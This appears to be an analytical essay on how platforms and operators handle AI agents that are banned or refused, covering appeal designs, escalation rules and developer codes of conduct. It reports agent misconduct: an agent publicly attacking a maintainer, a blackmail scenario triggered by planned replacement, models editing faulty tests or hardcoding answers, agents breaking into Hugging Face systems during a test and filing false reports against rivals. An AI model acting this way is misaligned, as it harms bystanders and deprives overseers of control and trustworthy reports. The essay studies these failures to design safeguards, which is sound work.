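An agent can also stop working because its model provider bans the operator. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. For the first half of 2026, a Chinese news article by ASI 启示录 (2026), *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Appeals grew more than sevenfold between the two periods, and the success rate rose to about 11%. The article also describes a developer whose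 rejection cited the usage policy but no particular clause, which makes it hard to know what a second appeal should address.

These rates aren't comparable with the European ones. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who never expected to win, and a user who waits two months for an outside decision is more likely to have a serious case. A low success rate can mean that a company makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them.

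The European Commission's public database can't settle the matter either. In May 2026 it contained about 3.3 billion statements of reasons from the previous six months. Platforms file a statement when they impose a restriction, so the database shows what they restricted and why, but not how many restrictions they later lifted. Platforms must report the number of complaints and reversals, and the median time to a decision, in their own transparency reports.

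### Who should hear the appeal?

Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, separates moderation decisions from appeals more strictly than GitHub does. On the two servers run by the organisation behind the software, the moderator who took the original action never reviews the appeal, according to Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*. A user who loses may appeal once more by emailing the head of moderation. Mastodon asks users to submit each appeal within 30 days and aims to process it within five business days.

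The short deadline helps moderators, who have less of the original context to look at as time passes. GitHub's six months give more time to an operator who discovers late that her agent's account is gone. For a project with a handful of volunteers, Mastodon's first step is more useful to copy because it needs only a second person, who is less likely to defend a decision they didn't make.

Meta's Oversight Board is much further removed from the original decision. Its outside members review a small selection of disputes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, usually after the user has completed Meta's own appeal. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual cases unless that would break the law, but it can decline the broader recommendations. In 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to its indefinite length, which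 had no basis in the company's published penalties. It told Facebook to reconsider the penalty within six months.

An operator could raise the same objection to a suspension with no end date and no stated conditions for return. But a board of this type can hear only a tiny share of disputes, so it is of little use to an operator who wants her account back this week. It is useful for questions that will come up thousands of times, such as whether a platform may suspend an operator for a fault in the agent framework.

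### The AppealMod experiment

All these procedures assume that a person can read the appeals. The volunteer moderators who run Reddit's communities must let people appeal against permanent bans, and they were already struggling to read the appeals before agents began to write them. Moderators across the site banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) calculated in *AppealMod* that if just 5% of those users had appealed, moderators would have had about 250,000 appeals to read.

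In interviews, moderators said that appeals took more effort from them than from banned users. A user could appeal with one sentence. The moderator then read through the user's history, asked why the user thought they had been banned, and sometimes got abuse in return. One moderator had started asking for appeals of at least 200 words as a sign of good faith. But the moderators didn't want software to decide for them, partly because talking to a banned user sometimes revealed that the ban had been a mistake.

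AppealMod therefore moved some of the work to the user and left the decision with the moderators:

1. A banned user replies to the ban message, which counts as an appeal.
2. A bot hides the appeal from the moderators and sends the user a link to a form.
3. The user copies out the reason for the ban, explains the rule in their own words, describes what happened, and says what they would do differently.
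4. The user also reads five sample comments and picks the ones the community should allow.
5. Once the user submits the form, the bot puts the appeal at the top of the moderators' inbox with a summary of the answers. A moderator talks to the user if necessary and decides.

The form's first step came from a three-week trial. Of 88 banned users, 34 completed the process, and 11 of those wrote that they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had told them. In four of the 88 cases, the message gave no reason. The final version sent appeals of bans without a stated reason directly to the moderators, since there is no point in questioning users about a rule nobody has named.

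The full experiment ran from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The system randomly assigned each appealing user to AppealMod or to Reddit's ordinary process. About 70% of the users assigned to AppealMod gave up before finishing the form, so the moderators saw only about 30% of that group's appeals. Yet they granted roughly the same number in both groups. The moderators also avoided most of the abuse, because 91.3% of the toxic appeals in the AppealMod group came from users who never finished the form.

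This is strong evidence that a short form can save moderators work without reducing the number of people they let back in. But someone with little time or limited English might have abandoned a good appeal. The experiment also measured success by the moderators' decisions, so it couldn't detect a fair appeal that they would have rejected in either group.

### Why effort filters people but may not filter agents

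The form works because it discourages users who mainly want to insult a moderator while adding little work for those who regret what they did and would have explained it anyway. Users who want to insult a moderator have to write several thoughtful answers first, and they usually give up.

An agent doesn't get bored or lose its temper. A language model can read a community's rules, explain them correctly and write a convincing statement of regret in seconds, and it could probably pick the permitted comments too. The experiment ended about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even human users would find the form much easier to fill in now. One of the interviewed moderators had a similar worry, that questions lose their value once people know which answers the moderators want.

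Good answers would also show how well a model understands the rules, while the reviewer needs to know whether the operator will supervise the agent. A form for operators should ask for facts that someone can check, such as which setting caused the repeated comments, when the operator changed it, and who approves the agent's comments now. An agent can invent answers to these questions too, but a false answer about the time of a change may contradict the platform's records. The questions would still save reviewers some work on each appeal, even if they no longer reduced the number of appeals.

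### A thousand automated appeals

Suppose agents file 1,000 appeals and each takes a person 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, which is more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. A volunteer with five hours a week would need well over a year. An agent that writes one appeal a minute could produce all 1,000 in under 17 hours.

The table compares ways to reduce the work. The assumptions are only illustrations, except for the 70%, which comes from the r/pics experiment.

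| Measure | Assumption | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| None | A person reviews all 1,000 | 333 hours |
| Extra questions, answered by people | 70% give up | 100 hours |
| Extra questions, answered by agents | Nobody gives up | 333 hours |
| One appeal per operator | 50 operators are behind the 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Verified human signature | People sign 200 | 67 hours |
| Refundable deposit | People pay for 200 | 67 hours |
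| Grouping identical cases | 20 groups, plus one minute to check each appeal | 23 hours |

**One appeal per operator** saves the most time in this example, but only if the platform knows which accounts belong to the same operator. If it has only email addresses, 50 people with 1,000 addresses look like 1,000 operators. The rule would also be unfair to a company that runs agents for many customers and has several unrelated accounts suspended, since it could contest only one. Allowing each operator one open appeal at a time would be fairer. The company would wait longer, but it could still have each suspension reviewed.

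**A verified human signature** means that a person confirms, through a login the agent can't use, that they have read the appeal and stand behind it. The signature gives the platform someone to warn under Article 23, but it can't prove that anyone read the appeal. At five seconds each, one person could sign 1,000 appeals in under an hour and a half, so the platform would also need to limit how many each person may sign. Honest operators would give up some privacy, and those without accepted identity documents might be unable to appeal unless the platform offered another way to verify them.

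**A refundable deposit** of $10 would tie up $10,000 for someone filing 1,000 appeals. The platform should keep it only if an appeal is manifestly unfounded, so that honest operators don't lose money over a close case. The deposit would still deter a student more than a company that can treat lost deposits as a business expense. In the EU, a platform covered by Article 20 probably couldn't require one, because complaints must be free. Projects and small platforms could, but handling payments and refunds would add work for the people the deposit is supposed to help.

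**Grouping identical cases** burdens honest operators the least. If GitHub changes a spam filter and it wrongly suspends 600 accounts whose agents use the same version of a framework, GitHub can restore all 600 once a person has found the fault, including those whose owners never appealed. The platform should group appeals by the decision they contest and the rule or filter behind it. Grouping by wording would be easy to defeat, because an agent can phrase one complaint in 1,000 ways.

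An operator whose case is unusual may get the answer meant for the group. The developer's agent might have used the faulty framework but also insulted a maintainer, or her account might have been the only one in the group that posted nothing. Each operator should be able to name a fact that sets their case apart, and a person should check whether it is true and would change the answer. Agents will invent such facts, which is why the table includes a minute for every appeal.

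A large platform should start with grouping and then allow each operator one open appeal at a time. It could ask for a signature only when one source files many appeals, and put people who can't verify themselves in a slower queue instead of turning them away. It should tighten these limits only for operators who repeatedly file groundless appeals. An operator who wins ten appeals in a row also uses more than three hours of reviewers' time, but the platform's mistakes made those appeals necessary.

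## What should an agent do when a platform refuses it?

When a maintainer closes an agent's pull request or an administrator blocks its account, the agent can accept the decision and stop, refer the dispute to its operator, file an appeal that the operator has approved, or object in its own name, as both the matplotlib agent and TomWikiAssist did.

| Response | Needed from the agent | Needed from the operator | Needed from the platform |
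|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and stop | Recognise the refusal and drop the task | Instructions that let a task end in a refusal | A clear refusal, preferably with the rule behind it |
| Refer to the operator | Send a message and wait | Read the message and decide | Nothing until the operator decides |
| File an approved appeal | Collect the records and perhaps draft the text | Check the text and take responsibility for it | A procedure and a person to review the appeal |
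| Object in its own name | An account that can still post | Nothing | Time to answer a complaint that no person stands behind |

An agent should accept most refusals. If a project closes the calendar fix because it bans agents, nothing the agent says would change the decision. The agent also has to avoid obvious workarounds, such as submitting the same change from a different account.

Models often keep going when they should stop. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models on tasks that could not be completed, as Gomez (2026) reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and they stopped promptly even less often. An operator can make stopping easier by telling the agent to offer a fix and report the maintainer's answer, rather than to get the fix merged. The agent can then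 complete its task even if the maintainer says no.

Referring the dispute to the operator makes sense when the maintainer may have the facts wrong or has asked a question that only a person can answer. This places no burden on the platform, because the agent and its operator discuss the dispute privately. If the operator appeals, the platform has to deal with the argument again, but a person has read it and can answer for it. An objection in the agent's own name requires the least work from the operator but creates the most for strangers on the platform. The best default is therefore for the agent to stop, tell the operator, and let them decide whether to appeal.

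### How escalation to the operator works

An operator can't approve everything an agent does, so the agent needs a short list of events that make it stop and ask. Four would cover most of the trouble in the known disputes:

- **A refusal.** Someone has closed the agent's contribution, warned it or blocked it.
- **A named person.** The agent is about to write about someone's character, motives or private life.
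- **A public statement.** The agent is about to publish something outside the discussion where it is working, such as a blog post.
- **An irreversible act.** The agent is about to send an email, delete data, spend money or reveal a name.

The attack on Shambaugh met at least three of these conditions, so an agent that recognised only one of them would still have stopped. The list is also short enough to be practical. If an agent opens 20 pull requests a week and projects turn down one in ten, refusals will produce about two messages a week. An operator who instead had to approve every comment would soon approve them without reading them.

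Once one of these events occurs, the agent stops writing to the project or person concerned. It can continue with unrelated work. It then sends the operator a summary, which for the calendar fix might read:

> The calendar library's maintainer closed the agent's pull request at 14:10, writing, "We don't accept pull requests from agents." The contribution guide contains this rule, but the agent did not check the guide before submitting. The agent has not commented since. You can leave the pull request closed, keep the fix in your own copy, or ask the project whether you may submit the fix yourself. If you don't answer, the pull request will stay closed.

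The summary should include the maintainer's exact words because an agent may misdescribe the dispute. The matplotlib agent called the refusal "gatekeeping", and an operator who read only that word might have told it to fight back. A link to the original discussion lets the operator check the agent's account.

If the operator doesn't answer, the agent should do nothing, because a false accusation may spread within an hour and a correct bug fix will still be correct in two weeks. The operator can approve urgent types of action in advance, such as removing malicious links from a page.

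The framework should enforce the pause where it can, because a model may miss an instruction or generate reasons not to follow it. A program can detect that a pull request has closed and hold every blog post as a draft until the operator releases it, but it is less reliable at recognising an insult. Two readers building their own agent software made a similar argument in comments on Shambaugh's last post. One pointed out that the matplotlib agent's only safeguards were in its personality file. The other described a design in which important actions wait for human approval, so the attack would have remained a draft.

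### "You respond, dont ask me"

The matplotlib agent could message its operator, but the operator's usual answer, as Shambaugh reproduces it, was "you respond, dont ask me". Another was "respond how you want". The operator had handed the decisions back to the agent in advance.

The blog made this worse because the operator wanted posts there instead of private messages. An agent can complain about a maintainer in a private report to its operator without hurting anyone, but this agent published its complaint on the blog before the operator had seen it.

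An agent framework could limit which approvals an operator can waive. The operator could let the agent answer technical questions about its code without asking, but would still have to approve each statement about a named person. If the framework is free software, a determined operator could remove this restriction, but doing so would be stronger evidence of carelessness than leaving a default unchanged.

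### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules for how a model should behave when it disagrees with an instruction or someone stops it. The rules mainly cover disputes with the company, the operator or the user, and give much less guidance on disputes with a stranger who runs a website.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, gives the most detailed guidance. If Claude disagrees with its instructions, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline, and to avoid drastic action on its own. It should object through channels that the people it works for would endorse, preferably before starting a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, which would include an unrequested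 attack on a maintainer.

Anthropic gives several reasons for this caution. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, can't always check facts or consult a colleague, and may be dealing with someone who is deceiving it. Its mistakes can repeat across many conversations. It can also reason its way, one plausible step at a time, to a harmful action. Whichever model wrote it, the matplotlib agent's post shows how that can happen, since it went from a real speedup to an accusation of hypocrisy.

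Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic itself, the businesses and developers who build on Claude, and users. A maintainer is none of these. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards people who are not its principals, but to treat any instructions in the material it reads as information, not commands. This protects operators from hidden instructions on web pages. Read literally, it also means that Claude should treat a maintainer's "please stop" only as information to consider.

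OpenAI takes a similar approach. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool for users and developers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that follows this rule shouldn't start a campaign against a maintainer because it has concluded that open source would be better off.

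Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals, expand their access, bypass restrictions in their environment or continue working after their authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the code. Using a second account to reopen a rejected pull request would probably count as bypassing a restriction.

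When a platform blocks an agent, the agent should stop, list what it has done, and let people decide what to reverse. If it deletes all its comments instead, it may destroy evidence and leave other people's replies without context. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test planned by Microsoft in which a model is likewise stopped partway through a file transfer and must halt without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative.

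Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and planned to start using a revised version in 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may differ from its constitution. These documents are therefore evidence of what the companies want, but only weak evidence of what an agent will do after a refusal.

All three companies rank instructions from the developer, the business and the user, but none includes a platform's maintainers in its ranking. An agent can still accept a maintainer's refusal without taking orders from the maintainer. Maintainers decide what enters their project, even though they have no authority over the agent. The operator never had the power to make that decision, so it could not delegate it to the agent.

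An agent should also stop when someone who appears to run the project asks it to, but check with its operator before acting on anything else that person tells it to do. The person could be a troll pretending to be a maintainer. Stopping at a troll's request loses the operator some time, but the operator may lose much more if the agent uploads its stored passwords.

### Does a way to raise concerns reduce harmful conduct?

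The best-known experiment on this question concerns blackmail. Other researchers had designed a simulated office in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds compromising information about him. In 2025 Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human adapted methods employers use against insider threats and gave models in that scenario a channel for escalating their concerns. Gomez recalls in the 2026 paper that the rate of harmful actions across ten models fell from 38.73% to 1.21%.

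That effect is very large, but it comes from one scenario built to provoke a particular kind of misconduct. In the 2026 experiment, Gomez instead gave eight models from five companies nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, some of which rejected correct answers. A model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the test files. In some runs, the models also received a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both. Gomez tested every model under every arrangement, with 360 runs per arrangement.

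| What the model received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in its instructions | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Of 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault.

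Models cheated in only two of the 154 runs in which they filed a report. Gomez takes this as a sign that reporting redirects models that would otherwise have cheated. But models may have reported in the runs where they were less likely to cheat anyway. The comparison between the groups is better evidence, since they had the same problems and models and differed only in what Gomez gave them.

Models often did not use the reporting channel they were given. Every model could also have mentioned the fault in its answer, which required no special tool. Monitoring of the models' visible reasoning and code comments found a concern in 797 of 1,800 runs, but only 213 of the final answers mentioned one. Models used the reporting tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone, and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy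 than with neither, and cheated less often only when it had both. Operators who give an agent a way to ask them questions should therefore also tell it when to ask.

The experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the accompanying advice, because the instructions told the models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez also chose models that had cheated in at least 8% of their initial runs, so the figures don't represent models in general. Nine problems from one benchmark are also a small sample of the ways a task can go wrong.

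### From a simulated office to a public platform

In a simulation, researchers can add a channel, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model behaves differently. They can't rerun the incidents of 2026 with one thing changed, such as a more attentive operator in the matplotlib dispute. But researchers also choose the simulation's pressure, temptation and alternatives, so we can't use the rate of blackmail in a simulated office to estimate how often agents will attack maintainers.

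A refusal on a public platform also differs from a faulty test. The maintainer may be right, in which case the agent has no error to report. Other people are watching, and the agent may have a blog. Most importantly, the person who receives the agent's report may not help. Neither experiment shows what happens when an operator ignores a report or replies "respond how you want". A useful follow-up would put agents in a simulated software project, have a maintainer refuse their work under a clear rule, and vary only the operator's answer. Researchers could then count how many agents stopped, tried another account or wrote about the maintainer.

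In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault. The evaluation included 198 tasks that no model had solved before. According to Gomez, these made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised to coordinate with one another. In its review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident, and proposed rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

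The agents also continued their intrusion for days after finding the correct answer, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. Someone who read a short report of that belief could have corrected it in a sentence. This is another reason for an agent to tell its operator what it thinks the rules are, not just that it is stuck.

### When several agents share the work

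An operator may run a team in which one agent picks projects, others write code and another answers comments. The agents then have to escalate problems to each other before a message reaches any human. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how well teams handle a problem that no single member is responsible for.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals impossible to meet together, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same model.

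The teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how well its model behaves alone.

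Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but they explained the gap in the news task less well.

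Requiring the programmers to escalate safety concerns to the project manager did not close the sepsis gap. One likely reason is that an agent can't escalate a problem it hasn't noticed, and agents that worked only on their own part rarely ran the finished program. Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any part of it.

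A team of agents that contributes to other people's projects can fail in the same way. Suppose a maintainer tells the comment-answering agent that the project doesn't accept work from agents. It replies politely and does nothing more. The agent that picks projects never sees the reply and selects another issue there the next morning. The project ends up with two unwanted pull requests, even though each agent followed its instructions. One agent should receive every refusal, keep a list of projects that have said no, and be able to halt the others. That agent should also write to the operator, who would otherwise get eight partial accounts of the same dispute.

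The study used only Anthropic's models and measured how they chose between safety and cost, not how they treated people, so its percentages don't apply to this setting. A safety lead can make sure that someone in the team notices a refusal, but it is still an agent, and the operator still has to answer for what the team did.

### The case for letting agents complain

TomWikiAssist's complaint about Wikipedia's editors also raises the question of whether an agent should have standing, meaning a right to bring a complaint in its own name and have someone decide it.

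One argument for standing is that an agent may hold relevant facts, such as the only record of which source it read or what it was told to do. TomWikiAssist's complaint, as The Wikipedian describes it, is a poor example because it was mostly about things editors could already see, such as the word "clanker" and the text meant to halt the model. The agent had better access than the editors to facts about its instructions and operator, but the editors could not verify what it told them. Its later blog post also left out the complaint, which is a reason to check an agent's account against the logs.

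A second argument is that giving agents a permitted way to object may keep them from objecting in worse ways. This fits the timing on Wikipedia, where TomWikiAssist complained on its talk page first and turned to its blog and Moltbook after Wikipedia had removed its access to that page. Gomez's results also suggest that a legitimate outlet can reduce misconduct. But agents don't always use the procedure available to them. The matplotlib agent published an attack when it could have asked another maintainer for a review. The outlet in Gomez's experiments was also a reporting channel supplied with the task, rather than a right to a response from volunteers on another website. A message to TomWikiAssist's operator could have served the same purpose without taking up any editor's time.

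The third argument is that AI systems' own interests might matter. Anthropic regards Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain but serious enough to justify caution. In its draft code, Microsoft states that its models are not conscious and rejects legal personhood and welfare for them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft concedes that the science is far from settled but argues that training models to imitate consciousness makes them harder to control. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticize Anthropic's constitution, discussing the harms of presenting an AI system as something close to a person and recommending that the document's ethical terms be based on human rights law.

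Even if Claude's interests matter, Wikipedia doesn't necessarily have to hear its complaints. It is unclear what the block would have harmed, since the account lost its access but the model behind it kept running in many other conversations. Anthropic also has far more influence over Claude's situation than a volunteer editor does. The company has promised to develop ways for Claude to express disagreement with it, and that is a more suitable place to start than a noticeboard for disputes between editors.

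### The case against, and a narrower alternative

The main argument against giving agents standing is that an agent faces no penalty for misusing it. A person who files a malicious complaint on Wikipedia risks their account and their reputation among people they know. TomWikiAssist was already blocked when it complained, so it had little left to lose. The most sensible part of its complaint was the request for an uninvolved editor to file it, because an editor who agreed would have had to decide that the complaint had merit and would have been answerable for wasting people's time if it didn't.

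An agent can also file unlimited complaints. TomWikiAssist filed only one, so its case doesn't show this problem, but a general right would have to cover agents that file thousands. Agents could also file complaints to harm others. Gomez cites a 2026 finding by Ye and Steinhardt that misaligned agents in simulated groups filed false reports to eliminate competitors. The almost perfectly accurate reports in Gomez's own experiment came from agents that worked alone and had no rivals to remove.

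The most serious objection in this case is the risk of blurring human responsibility. TomWikiAssist had written on its user page that it took responsibility for the accuracy of its edits, which an agent can't do in any useful sense. Its complaint then moved the discussion from the unapproved edits to the manners of the people who had found them. Someone had apparently changed the agent's code so that editors could no longer halt it, and that person never joined the discussion. The complaint's argument about the operator's privacy had some force, but the operator could have made it themselves, under a pseudonym if necessary.

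A platform can consider an agent's evidence without giving the agent a right to complain, just as a court can examine dashboard camera footage without treating the camera as a party to the case. An operator who appeals could attach the agent's logs and its explanation of what happened, marked as machine-generated. The reviewer would give more weight to a log that matches the platform's own records than to an unsupported explanation. If the operator chose not to appeal, the platform wouldn't have to respond.

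This leaves a gap when the operator is the problem. An agent told to harass someone can't usefully ask the operator who gave the instruction to approve a complaint about it. It can still decline the task, which Anthropic generally prefers to more drastic action. If it does warn the platform, staff should treat the warning like an anonymous tip and check the facts before acting against anyone. The same applies when an agent reports a security hole or another agent's misconduct. A credible warning of danger is worth investigating even if the system that produced it has no right to a reply.
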